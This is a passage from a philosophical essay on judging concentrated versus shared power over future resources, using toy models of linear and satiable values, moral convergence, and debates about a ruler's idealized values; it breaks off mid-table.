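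This result depends on few other people having linear views. If ten people have them, including the one who is right, and they divide the surplus equally, each gets about 0.09. That roughly matches Forethought's guess that people with altruistic preferences might make up about ten times as large a share of those with linear preferences of any kind as they do of the population. If all 100 people have linear views that are worthless to one another, the score falls back to 0.01. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought finds the same levelling off in its auction of galaxies. Once the group is large enough to include someone who will compete for distant resources, adding people reduces the variance without changing the expected value. In its models, the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million, but Forethought warns that these figures depend heavily on guesses about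 how common each type of person is.

### Everyone's views combined

For the combined standard, suppose that all 100 people want different things and their views are linear. Every way of using up the resources then gives the same sum of scores. A controller who scores 1 while everyone else scores 0 produces a sum of 1, and so do equal shares, which give each person 0.01. The controller's future therefore attains all of the attainable sum, even though 99 of the 100 people consider it worthless.

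The Nash product, which multiplies people's scores, gives the same future 0 and gives equal shares the highest available score. If expected scores were multiplied instead, the lottery and equal shares would tie, because each person's expected score is 0.01 in both.

With satiable views, the attainable sum is 100, because there is just enough to satisfy everyone. Equal shares attain all of it. A controller satisfies only himself, so his future attains 1/100 of the sum and still scores 0 by the product.

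In the linear case, the lottery and equal shares tie even when some people want the same thing, though the scores change. Suppose ten people share a linear view. Each unit used their way now counts ten times, so the sum reaches its maximum of 10 when everything goes to their use. One of them in sole control would attain 100%, while anyone else in control would attain 10%. The lottery's expected result and the result of equal shares are both 19%. An evaluator who uses the sum with linear views should therefore want the largest bloc to get everything, which is an odd goal for a supporter of shared power.

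### The evaluator's own values

Now suppose that one of the 100 people is doing the scoring, by her own linear values. Let r be what a unit of resources is worth to her when someone else uses it their way, compared with 1 when it goes to her own preferred use. So far r has been 0. Under equal shares, she values her own hundredth fully and the other 99 hundredths at r:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × r = (1 + 99r) / 100

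Under the lottery, she has a 1% chance of being the controller and a 99% chance of living under someone whose future she scores at r, so her expected score is the same. Both futures score 0.01 if r = 0 and 0.109 if r = 0.1.

Once she knows that a stranger has won, she will slightly prefer equal shares. If she scores the stranger's rule at r = 0.05, equal shares score 0.0595. The difference is always (1 − r)/100, and with eight billion people instead of 100 it would be less than one eight-billionth. If she isn't one of the 100, there is no difference, because both futures consist entirely of other people's uses and both score r.

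Forethought illustrates how little an ordinary share of power might be worth by this standard. It imagines someone with a billionth of all global power in a world where nobody else's values converge with hers. Because she might influence major decisions or trade with others, it supposes that the future will achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would achieve if she held all the power, which is ten times her share of power. If she spent her life increasing her power a hundredfold, that fraction would rise to a millionth.

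Her score for both futures therefore depends almost entirely on r. Some commenters on the essay expected that, after reflection, they would value other people getting what they want, which would make r fairly high. Forethought doubts this, because after that much reflection both she and the others may be extraordinarily different from who they are now. It compares her to a six-year-old who is sure that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

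With satiable values, a much smaller r is enough. Equal shares score 1, because she has her own hundredth. A stranger's rule also scores 1 once r reaches 0.01, since a whole unit at one-hundredth of the value satisfies her as well as a hundredth of a unit at full value. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the general point that on a bounded view, which puts a ceiling on value, a civilization can make up for using resources badly by using more of them. So the low score for a satiable controller depends on his use of the resources being almost worthless to her.

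### A use that suits everyone

People who want different things can sometimes get them from the same resources. Forethought suggests that hedonists, who care about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Such agreements don't depend on the views being similar. Two people who both think worship is what matters, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

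In the earlier example of 100 people with linear views, we can add a use that is worth 0.9 per unit to every one of them, no matter whose resources go to it. If the whole unit goes to this use, everyone scores 0.9 and the sum is 90. The controller still prefers his own use, which is worth 1 to him, so the sum under his rule is still 1. His share of the attainable sum falls from 100% to 1/90, or about 1.1%, because the best attainable sum has risen from 1 to 90 while his future has stayed the same.

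Equal shares also fall to 1.1%. Each person still gets more from using a hundredth of the unit his or her own way (0.01) than from putting it towards the shared use (0.009). But 100 powerholders can make a deal. If they all switch to the shared use, the score rises from 0.01 to 0.9 by each person's own values, and it is also 0.9 by moral truth if one of them is right. Nobody can offer the controller a similar deal, because he already has everything and would go from 1 to 0.9.

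A deal isn't easy to keep, however. If 99 people switch and one doesn't, the one who holds out scores

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901

which is slightly more than the 0.9 he would get by joining in. Everyone has the same temptation, and if they all give in they are back to 0.01. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines this problem. A contract that takes effect only if all 100 people sign removes the temptation, but a single stubborn or confused person can wreck it. A contract that needs only 90 signatures is less fragile, but then each person may hope that 90 others will sign. After looking at several voluntary schemes, Forethought tentatively prefers a government that can tax people and spend the money on what they jointly value. A shared future of that kind gives people less control of their own shares than the one in the example.

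Forethought works through a larger case, in which ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person values a dollar spent on simulations of themselves five billion times as much as a dollar spent on a common good that everyone values. A single ruler would spend $400 on ordinary needs and the rest on simulations. With equal shares and no coordination, people would spend $4 trillion on ordinary needs, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the common good. If they coordinated, they would spend $99 trillion on the common good.

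The 0.9 in the example is very optimistic. Forethought doesn't expect a use close to ideal for 100 different value systems to exist in most cases. With only two people, even a perfect hybrid can at most double what each gets. But a deal among 100 people can be worthwhile at much less than 0.9. If the shared use is worth m per unit to everyone, switching to it beats equal shares whenever m is above 0.01, and the controller then attains 1/(100m) of the attainable sum. With m = 0.02, that is half. The deal would give everyone a score of only 0.02, so it would lose 98% of the attainable value by moral truth or by anyone's own values, but attain all of it by the sum.

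This kind of shared use also gives a linear evaluator a reason to want more powerholders. In reply to OscarD, Moorhouse suggested that people with linear views might gain more from trade when more people have power, though he said he hadn't thought it through. The example supports his suggestion, because ten powerholders would switch only to a shared use worth more than 0.1 to each of them, while 100 would switch to one worth more than 0.01.

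Concentrated power can also lead to more of the shared use. Suppose that each person's private wants run out after 1/100 of the unit, and that anything left over goes to the shared use. A controller would spend 0.01 on himself and 0.99 on the shared use. With equal shares, each person would have a hundredth and spend all of it on private wants. If the shared use is what moral truth recommends, and the true view is linear, the controller's future scores 0.99 and equal shares score 0. A deal would help only if people cared enough about the shared use to give up their private wants for it. Forethought finds the same pattern for some kinds of preferences. It also notes that if people devote a fixed fraction of what they have to shared goals, as many seem to do today, the number of people who hold power makes no difference.

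Forethought also describes a reason a single ruler might choose the shared use after all. If agents elsewhere in the universe make decisions much as he does, his choosing the shared use is evidence that they will choose it too, and he values what they create. He would then be in roughly the position of someone in a crowd that has made a deal. But he would have to believe these agents exist and accept a decision theory that counts such evidence as a reason to act.

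### Uses that some people count as harmful

So far, the worst anyone could do with the resources was waste them. Suppose instead that one of the 100, Otto, wants something everyone else scores at −1 per unit.

With linear views, this doesn't break the tie. If moral truth is the standard, ten people are right, and the true view also scores Otto's use at −1, equal shares score 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The lottery has the same expected score, since it has a 1% chance of picking Otto. If his use is 100 times as bad, both scores fall to −0.9. The lottery still has a 99% chance of giving him nothing, while equal shares guarantee that he gets his hundredth.

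A satiable view can also rank the lottery above equal shares, reversing the earlier result. Suppose it caps goods and bads separately, so that 1/100 of the unit is enough to reach 1 on the good side and −1 on the bad side. Equal shares then reach both caps and score 0. The lottery has a 10% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −1, for an expected score of 0.09. Moorhouse raised this difficulty with OscarD's argument. If the value of good things levels off, a reasonable view will probably be more sensitive to bad things, and the expected quantity of bad things may also grow with the number of people who have power. But if the view subtracts bads from goods before applying the cap, equal shares still score 1, because the net 9/100 is well above the 1/100 required.

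Otto can do even more damage if it takes few resources. Forethought considers "destroyers", who could wipe out everyone's value by acting alone, for example by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads across the universe. If Otto is a destroyer and is able to act, equal shares score 0 by any of these views, while the lottery has a 99% chance of avoiding him. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy that much. When it includes destroyers in its auction model, using what it calls a wild guess at how rare they are, adding more powerholders stops helping at about 10,000.

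Harm can also come from people who don't want it for its own sake. When many people have resources to bargain with, someone can threaten to do what others hate unless they give in. Forethought calculates that if carried-out threats use up 1% of all resources, the future loses only about two percentage points of value when bads and goods weigh the same (0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98). If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than extinction (0.99 − 1 = −0.01). A single controller has nobody to threaten, which is an advantage of his rule on views that weigh suffering heavily.

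The 100 people could vote to ban Otto's use. That would help by every standard here except Otto's own values, but a majority could also ban the right use. Forethought compares banning the right use to the bans on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist may see as bans on some of the best experiences money can buy.

### A controller who doesn't win by lottery

Real rulers aren't chosen by lottery, and the process that selects them may favour people who are worse than average. If the true view is linear and the controller has probability c of holding it, his future has an expected score of c, compared with k/100 for equal shares. With k = 10, equal shares score 0.10. The controller's future has an expected score of 0.05 if the selection process halves the chances of people with the right view, and 0.30 if it picks one of them 30% of the time. If the true view is satiable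 and nobody's use is harmful, even careful selection can at best match equal shares.

If all 100 linear views are different and nobody's use is harmful, any controller attains the whole attainable sum, so it doesn't matter by that standard who the controller is. The traits of people who seize power do matter to an evaluator who judges by moral truth or by her own values, and she would have to explain why they matter to a colleague who adds up everyone's scores.

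Selection affects groups too. Forethought warns that people who seize power together are likely to have similar backgrounds. If ten powerholders think alike, the chance that at least one is right is much closer to the 10% for a single controller than to the 67% for ten people drawn independently.

A controller may also care about other people. If views are satiable, he can't benefit from more than a hundredth of the unit, so he could give each of the others a hundredth and lose nothing by his own values. His future would then score the same as equal shares by every standard. So even the slightest goodwill would close the gap in the case where a selfish controller does worst compared with sharing. If his values are linear, anything he gives away is a loss by those values.

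### Separating the standard from the shape of the values

The table uses k = 1, so all 100 people want different things and one of them is right. With k = 1 and r = 0, moral truth and the evaluator's own values give the same numbers, so they share a row. The lottery's scores are expected scores. The sum is shown as a share of the highest attainable sum. For the Nash product, the table shows the 100th root of the product of all 100 scores, as a share of the highest attainable root. Figures in brackets are for equal shares after a deal to put everything into the shared use. In the last two columns, everyone but Otto scores his use at −1 per unit if views are linear, and satiable views cap goods and bads separately.

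| Standard | Future | Linear | Satiable | Linear, with a shared use worth 0.9 | Linear, with Otto | Satiable, with Otto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truth, or own values with r = 0 | Lottery | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| | Equal shares | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 (0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Own values with r = 0.1 | Lottery | 0.109 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.98 |
| | Equal shares | 0.109 | 1 | 0.109 (0.9) | 0.098 | 0 |
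| Sum of everyone's scores | Lottery | 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| | Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 0.011 (1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nash product (100th root) | Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, or undefined if Otto wins | 0, or undefined if Otto wins |
| | Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 0.011 (1) | 0 | 0 |

In the linear column, the lottery scores 0.01, 0.109, 1 or 0 depending only on the standard, since the same person controls the same resources each time. These differences are little help in deciding whether power should be shared, because equal shares score the same as the lottery by every standard except the Nash product. The Nash product scores them differently because it penalizes uneven results, whatever people's views are.

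The gap between 0.01 and 1 in the satiable column arises instead because a small share is enough to satisfy each view, and a controller's extra resources are useless even to him. Changing the standard doesn't explain this gap, since it appears under moral truth, under the evaluator's own values with r = 0, and under the sum. With a shared use, the gap between 0.01 and 0.9 depends on people's values and on whether they make a deal.

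The lottery does better than equal shares in one pair of cells. An evaluator with satiable values and r = 0.1 is fully satisfied by any ruler except Otto, because a tenth of the value from the whole unit is ten times what she needs. The lottery has a 99% chance of choosing someone other than Otto, whereas under equal shares he is certain to get the hundredth that cancels out everything good.

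## Whether one person's idealized values would match anyone else's

An evaluator's score for a stranger's rule depends on how much she would value what the stranger does with the galaxies. This is r in the example of 100 people, where the figures of 0 and 0.1 were only illustrations. Whether r is close to 0 or close to 1 depends largely on convergence, meaning how far different people would arrive at the same values after learning the relevant facts and reflecting.

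If everyone's idealized values were exactly the same, r would be 1, and a controller who reflected and acted on the result would do with the galaxies what the evaluator would have done. The sum, the product and the worst-off rule would also match her judgment, because everyone would give each future the same score. Only judging by moral truth could lead to a different result, since everyone might agree on something false. But if idealized values diverge, the controller's future can score 1 by his values and almost 0 by hers, and its score by the combined standard depends on the aggregation rule.

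### Why people might agree after reflection

Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Others come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit to if someone pointed them out. Good advice could remove both kinds of disagreement. Humans may also be bad at moral philosophy. Nick Bostrom, whom Forethought quotes, compares our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs". If he is right, their failure to agree so far is weak evidence about what much better reasoners would conclude.

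Human minds have a lot in common. People have similar bodies, genes and brains, and nearly all grow up among other people who teach them how to behave. Most of them like friendship, play and beauty. An evaluator who knows only that a stranger is human can reasonably expect him to care about some of the same things she does.

Learning more can bring together values that looked opposed, but it can also change values without making them more alike. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) imagines an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so neither still believes in a single "future self". The egoist now has to work out what she cared about when she cared about that self. If it was psychological connection, she may notice that she is also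 connected to other people, though more weakly, and move towards the utilitarian. If it was her current experience, she may stop caring even about next week. The post allows for a range of results, and calls the convergent end "moral realism" and the divergent end "moral anti-realism".

Pleasure might lead people to similar values more reliably. If Hewitt is right that goodness is a felt quality of pleasant experiences, people may come to recognize the best experiences by having them. Forethought sees some merit in a similar view, on which people who only wanted what was best for themselves could end up enjoying the same kinds of experience, without anyone trying to make the world better. But Forethought warns that the best experiences may be too alien for this to work. A bat can't find out what it's like to be a human without ceasing to be a bat, and people may be unable to find out what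 the most valuable kinds of bliss are like without ceasing to be human.

### What past agreement is evidence of

Some philosophers think history already shows moral views converging. Michael Smith argued that people have settled entrenched disagreements partly by moral argument, which is a reason to expect fully rational people to settle the rest. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines this argument and a similar one from Michael Huemer, who points to a trend towards liberal views on slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage that has affected almost every country. Forethought adds evidence from the World Values Survey. As societies industrialize and then come to depend on knowledge work, their values shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" and from "survival" to "self-expression". Most countries that aren't democracies now claim to be, which would have seemed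 bizarre 200 years ago.

The trend towards liberal values is real, but its cause is less clear. Their success might be due to a few historical accidents, and Forethought suggests that modern values could have been much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values might have spread because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once human labour has no economic value. Or countries might adopt them because conforming helps them trade and avoid wars. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that its members should give up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so their beliefs eventually changed as well as their behaviour, but it would be odd to credit moral argument for this.

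People also more easily see progress in a trend that produced their own values. A total utilitarian could regard the fall in family size over the last two centuries as an enormous loss. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four. The same utilitarian could also point to factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900 and now kill over 70 billion land animals a year.

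Experiments suggest how people can come to agree without learning anything. Hassan describes a 1936 study by Muzafer Sherif in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. At first they saw very different movements, but their judgments converged when they had to report them in front of the group. The movement was an illusion, so their agreement didn't come from learning how far the light had really moved. Hassan also cites a 2015 study in which young Chinese men were more willing to accept an unfair offer when an attractive woman made it.

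These studies show that social pressure and personal charm can produce agreement, but not how much moral agreement comes about that way. To test Smith's claim, a study of moral deliberation would need to measure not only whether a group's opinions moved closer together, but also whether people kept their new opinions in private, whether it was arguments or pressure that changed their minds, and whether separate groups with different starting points reached the same views. Even then, it would follow ordinary people for only months or perhaps years, so it could show which way reflection first moves people's views but not where a million years of it would leave them.

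Even if everyone converged, moral realism might still be false. Hassan quotes Bernard Williams, who thought human beings might well come to share an ethical outlook, but not because of how things actually are, as can happen in science. They might have the same subjective values, as most people like sweet food. It is also unclear who should count as a good enough reasoner, or what conditions are good enough for reflection, and small changes to either standard might create or destroy the agreement. What people find self-evident also changes over time, so careful thinkers born in the 17th century might agree with one another after reflection and still disagree with those born today.

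If an evaluator judges by her own values and the controller would want what she wants, her score doesn't depend on whether they both discovered the moral truth or just happen to have similar tastes. But an evaluator who judges by moral truth needs some reason to think that the agreement reflects that truth, and agreement among humans alone is weak evidence that it does.

### Small differences and long reflection

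Forethought doubts that present moral agreement will last, partly because people today agree mostly about means. A hedonist and someone who thinks wellbeing consists in getting what you want will both support curing malaria because health helps with almost everything, though neither thinks health is good in itself. When everyone is healthy and rich, they will start to build what they each value for its own sake, and these things may have little in common.

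Forethought imagines two views, each with a list of improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with ending easily curable diseases, then extreme poverty. Much further down, the lists diverge, and the next step towards a near-best future on one view makes a near-best future on the other impossible. People holding the two views could work together happily for centuries before reaching that point, without noticing that they disagreed.

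The essay also compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. If they walk 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection, so people's values may be close now only because they haven't had much chance to diverge.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers future agreement from present agreement, but it doesn't show that people's values will drift apart. The comparison treats reflection as at least partly a random walk. If reflection instead tends to lead people toward the same values, those who start far apart will get closer the more they reflect. A moral realist may well expect this, as may someone who thinks human nature is strong enough to pull people back to the same few concerns.

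But technology could erode the shared human nature that might otherwise lead people's idealized values to converge. Some people may choose to stay basically human while others upload their minds and redesign themselves in many different ways. They may also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. After enough of this, two people who were once close friends might share very little of that human nature.

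Values could also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. Patient people who care about others may save more and have more children, and so come to control more of the world. But people can be patient in pursuit of almost anything, including building shrines to themselves, and the most important decisions may be made before patient people have gained much control. The process also wouldn't work under a single controller, because patient people would have no rivals to outgrow.

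### Two hedonists who disagree about bliss

Suppose two people converge much further than most people ever do, and both become classical utilitarians who want the greatest total balance of pleasure over pain. Forethought argues that they may still disagree about what a mostly-great future looks like. To agree, they would need to share a view of what pleasure is and which sizes and types of brain, or other physical structure, produce it most efficiently. Even if both think the right computation is enough to produce a mind, they would also have to agree on which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. If moral realism is false, nothing about the experiences themselves settles how valuable they are. Forethought compares hoping that shared human preferences will settle their value to hoping that two people will pick the same needle out of "an astronomical haystack".

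Suppose the two hedonists, Ada and Bea, both value a pleasant human life at 1 per unit of resources. After long reflection, Ada's favourite experience is a kind of serenity, worth 1,000 per unit to her and 50 to Bea. Bea's favourite is a kind of ecstasy, worth 1,000 to her and 60 to Ada. Each thinks a universe full of the other's favourite experience would be at least 50 times as good as one full of pleasant human lives. But if a universe full of serenity is the best feasible future by Ada's values, one full of ecstasy scores only 60/1,000, or 0.06, by those same values.

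Sharing the future doesn't help much if there are many such hedonists. If 100 of them divide the resources equally, and each values the others' favourite experiences 6% as much as her own, the future scores (1 + 99 × 0.06)/100, or about 0.07, by each person's values.

These low scores depend on the figure of 60 as well as on the disagreement. If Bea's ecstasy were worth 900 to Ada, a universe full of it would score 0.9, and Ada would have little reason to care which of them was in charge. So people can favor different uses of resources and still score each other's futures highly, as long as they think each other's favorites are nearly as good as their own. Forethought's argument relies on its earlier claim that a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, and also on people disagreeing about which uses those are. Someone who expects most kinds of intense bliss to be roughly equally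 valuable can accept that earlier claim and still expect r to be high.

Two people who aren't both hedonists have more to disagree about. Forethought calls such open questions "free parameters". They include which theory of welfare is correct, whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good off against another, and the exact shape of the curve if some goods have diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten such questions and two people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each. If their answers are independent, the chance that they agree on all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 95% per question, it is about 60%. Real answers are probably correlated, which would raise both probabilities, and some disagreements might make very little difference to how much value is achieved.

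There are also many ways to idealize each person, so even people who start with the same values could end up with different idealized ones. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, illustrates this with beer. Someone who dislikes beer could keep drinking it until he likes it, and would then be glad he had. He could also leave it alone and never miss it. Both outcomes are stable, and which he reaches depends on his history. The commenter thinks good and evil might be acquired tastes in the same way.

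Another participant in that discussion doubts that tastes are so arbitrary. After a first dose of prescribed opioids, this person couldn't stop thinking about them for a month, but eventually concluded that they weren't worth wanting, and didn't enjoy a later dose. On this view, people value different things mainly because they stop learning too soon. That may be true of drugs, which turn out to be worse than they first seem. It's less convincing for Ada and Bea, because serenity and ecstasy may both be as good as they seem.

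### Partial agreement and trade

MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from under 1% in *What We Owe The Future* to 5–10%, but he still doesn't think most people would converge on the right values and be moved by them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues against that view.

Forethought is more hopeful about partial agreement combined with trade. A minority of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, might reach the correct view, care about acting on it, and bargain for resources that other people don't especially want. Forethought thinks this is the most likely way to get a mostly-great future if such futures are a narrow target.

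Partial agreement helps much less if a single controller decides the future, because a controller chosen at random would have only a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to that minority. The 5–10% is an average over many possible futures, some with widely shared power and some without, so it can't be used as an estimate for a future under a single controller.

### Whether people are paperclippers to one another

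Yudkowsky has long argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future can lose almost all its worth by leaving out one thing that matters. If the beings who shape it don't mind boredom, for example, they might replay one excellent experience forever. He mainly uses this to argue that AI systems must inherit human values in detail. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks what follows if we apply the same reasoning to other humans.

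The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for fragility is called "extremal Goodhart". Among the options people ordinarily face, those that score well by one set of values tend to score well by a slightly different set. But someone with enormous power can search a far larger space of options, where this correlation may fail. The option that scores highest by the first set could then be no better, by the second, than a random arrangement of matter. In the usual example, an AI with slightly wrong values fills the universe with something as worthless as paperclips.

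This argument applies to humans as well as to AI. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with repeated bliss, or with life inside a machine that simulated wonderful experiences, both of which Yudkowsky counts as ways to lose nearly everything. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering, often think alike and read the same blogs. But with enough power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith wonders whether even the classical utilitarians would split into supporters of "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", with different ideas of perfect pleasure. He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then end up on opposite sides of the region.

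Optimists can reply that humans would converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He accepts that humans have more in common with each other than with AI systems, but nobody has shown that they have enough in common to converge. Some similarities may even make agreement harder. If Bob mostly wants good things for Bob and Sally mostly wants good things for Sally, their minds work the same way, but they want different people to have the galaxies.

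Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that no one can trust anyone else with the future. A person may not even be able to trust herself next year, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change her values. Carlsmith doesn't endorse that conclusion, and he notes that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and he doubts the argument from extremal Goodhart because it doesn't show when or why two sets of values should diverge. But people who think slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI and harmless in a human controller still need to identify what makes human differences safer, and having a human body isn't obviously enough.

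A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that if powerful beings with different values were a threat in themselves, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. The commenter doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion, even though he would have a larger share of the power. This is a good reason not to treat every difference in values as a danger. But eight billion people work for one another, trade and keep each other in check, while the subjects of a single controller can do little to restrain him.

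### What Vladimir Putin would want on reflection

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, considers Putin's idealized values, a harder case than two friendly utilitarians. He uses "CEV" for one man's idealized values, although Yudkowsky's term mainly refers to combining the values of many people. In the post, which was on the forum LessWrong by 19 April 2026, Habryka imagines that Putin has everything he wants, no longer has to fight to stay in power, and can learn any fact and make himself wiser. He guesses that the result would probably be pretty good, at least compared with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values.

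Habryka doesn't rely on moral realism, and he allows that humans might diverge radically as they reflect. He argues that the traits we call evil matter less than people think. Autocrats have to buy off cronies and crush rivals to keep power, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do if they were secure. Putin has friends and presumably people he loves. Getting to the top of a state takes competence more than cruelty, and Habryka puts Putin at only about the 90th percentile for evil. Even a ruler who wanted vast numbers of servants or admirers would probably not fill the universe with suffering, because the most efficient servant needn't be able to suffer. Habryka compares this to the ideal cow for producing meat, which would be a mass of muscle and fat with no mind.

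Several people replied that cruelty might survive reflection. Thane Ruthenis thinks many people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake. A religious zealot might learn that there is no God and still want a hell, because he has come to believe that justice requires the wicked to burn. Another commenter points out that a man who hates Bob may foresee that honest reflection would soften him, and so choose to reflect only in ways that keep Bob in pain. Habryka answers that this looks like a dysfunctional loop that people would escape if they thought about it. He puts the chance that Putin has an active taste for torture at about 3%.

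Ruthenis also describes a ruler who isn't especially sadistic. He keeps a small court whose members live and die at his whim, and stores the rest of the universe's resources to prolong his own life. No great civilization exists to outweigh the court's misery. Habryka replies that almost everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos. This is a fair point about most people, but the ruler would have to give his descendants resources he could have used to stay alive.

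Zach Stein-Perlman raises the separate possibility that Putin might not reflect at all. People dislike changing their minds, and a ruler may ignore advisers who tell him his convictions are wrong. Habryka finds this hard to imagine over centuries, because Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have to work at staying the same. Another commenter answers that Putin could become far more intelligent without reconsidering what he wants, and that his current values give him reason to protect them.

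This last reply is the most damaging to the post as a forecast. A ruler has a reason to seek intelligence because it helps him get whatever he wants, but he has no such general reason to reconsider what he wants. If he never does, his future will reflect his actual values, and any agreement between his idealized values and everyone else's won't help anyone. Habryka accepts that most worlds in which Putin ended up in charge would probably be "much dumber" than the one he describes.

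Nobody in the discussion has much evidence about whether people's idealized values would match. Habryka suggests a simple survey of how common some of these preferences are. It could show how many people would want a hell without a God, but it would only measure their views before reflection.

### The kind of person who seizes power

A ruler who took power by force probably isn't a typical human. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks people willing to seize power for themselves are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others) and may also be vengeful or sadistic. But he notes that such people often behave badly because they benefit from it, and a secure ruler surrounded by abundance has less to gain. In what he describes as a rough research note, he tentatively concludes that AI takeover would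 be less bad than human takeover.

One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and that such people seek power often enough to raise the chance to about 10% for a sole ruler. The commenter also looked at hereditary monarchs who had led fairly easy lives and judged that about half of them ruled well. Monarchs are a useful comparison because they didn't have to fight for the throne, but one person's quick reading of history is weak evidence.

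Others in that thread disagree about whether the climb to power favours sadists. Ambitious people often have to hurt rivals, but those who enjoy it don't necessarily have an advantage. Similarly, baseball players have to run, but one commenter doubts that a love of running helps anyone become a great player. A sadist may also waste effort on cruelty and find it harder to keep allies. Davidson makes a related argument, that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on their long-term goals. He uses it to reassure readers about AI, but it seems to apply to people too. Seizing power shows that someone will break the rules, but it is only moderate evidence of how they would want to use distant galaxies.

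Davidson's standard is "human moral standards", or what is good "by human lights", and in one place he specifies liberal Western standards. Most people admire honesty and patience, so this standard works well enough when he compares humans and AI systems on those traits. It is less suited to the long-run use of the universe, because it assumes that humans share one standard for that, which Carlsmith and Forethought doubt. Davidson also observes that people fall far short of their own moral standards, but people who behave badly might still want, on reflection, what everyone else would want.

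### Disagreeing about the man or about the standard

People who disagree about Putin may have different beliefs about his psychology, or they may agree about that and judge the same futures differently. A simple calculation can separate the two. Suppose that his rule would be worth 0.5 if he turned out to be reasonably humane, and −b if he turned out to be a sadist, on the scale where extinction is 0. If the chance that he is a sadist is p, the expected score is

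0.5 × (1 − p) − b × p

| Chance that he is a sadist | b = 1 | b = 10 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.455 | 0.185 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 0.35 | −0.55 | −9.6 |
| 40% | −0.1 | −3.7 | −39.7 |

Two people in the same column share a standard but disagree about Putin, and more evidence about him, or about how power affects people, could bring them to agree. Two people in the same row agree about Putin but disagree about b, which is how bad a cruel universe would be compared with how good a kind one would be. At Habryka's 3%, extinction becomes preferable once b is above about 16, and evidence about Putin can't settle whether it is.

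Ruthenis writes that he currently expects Putin's rule to be worse than extinction. His stated reasons are mostly about psychology, but he adds that the bad worlds would be very bad, so he and Habryka may disagree partly about b.

Another commenter's disagreement with Habryka is almost entirely about the standard. Habryka concedes that a vengeful ruler might torture Bob on Earth forever, but he thinks enough flourishing lives elsewhere would outweigh it. The commenter would rather have no future at all than a new paradise in which one person suffers for as long as physically possible. Even if they agreed on everything Putin would do, including to Bob, Habryka would score the future above 0 and the commenter would score it below. The commenter is less certain when people who already exist would lose the paradise. The commenter would also accept some risk of terrible suffering if civilization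 as a whole chose it from behind a veil of ignorance, especially if individuals could opt out.

Habryka mainly compares a future shaped by Putin's values with an empty or inhuman universe, and any score above 0 beats an empty one. He says that such a future would be worth less to him than one shaped by his own values, but not how much less. Someone could agree with Habryka that a future shaped by Putin's idealized values would be far better than nothing and still score it at 0.01, which would mean losing 99% of the attainable value.

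## Comparing futures when unsure which standard is right

More evidence about Putin can't settle which standard an evaluator should judge him by. She may find several standards partly convincing and give, say, equal credence (degree of belief) to moral truth and to the sum of everyone's idealized views. Percentages from different standards aren't in the same unit, so she can't simply average them to get a single score.

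The example of 100 people with linear views shows the problem. If only one person is right, a controller picked by lottery has an expected score of 0.01 by moral truth and 1 by the sum. The average is 0.505, just enough for a mostly-great future. If a shared use worth 0.9 to everyone becomes available, his score by the sum falls to 0.011 and the average falls to about 0.01, although he does the same thing in both cases.

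### Three views of a comfortable utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the same problem arises between moral views. They take three kinds of utilitarianism and give each a credence of one third. The first puts no limit on how good or bad a future can be. The second has a ceiling on value and also a floor. The third has the same ceiling but no floor, so bad futures can be bad without limit. The three views score four futures as follows, with common-sense utopia confined to the solar system:

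| Future | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
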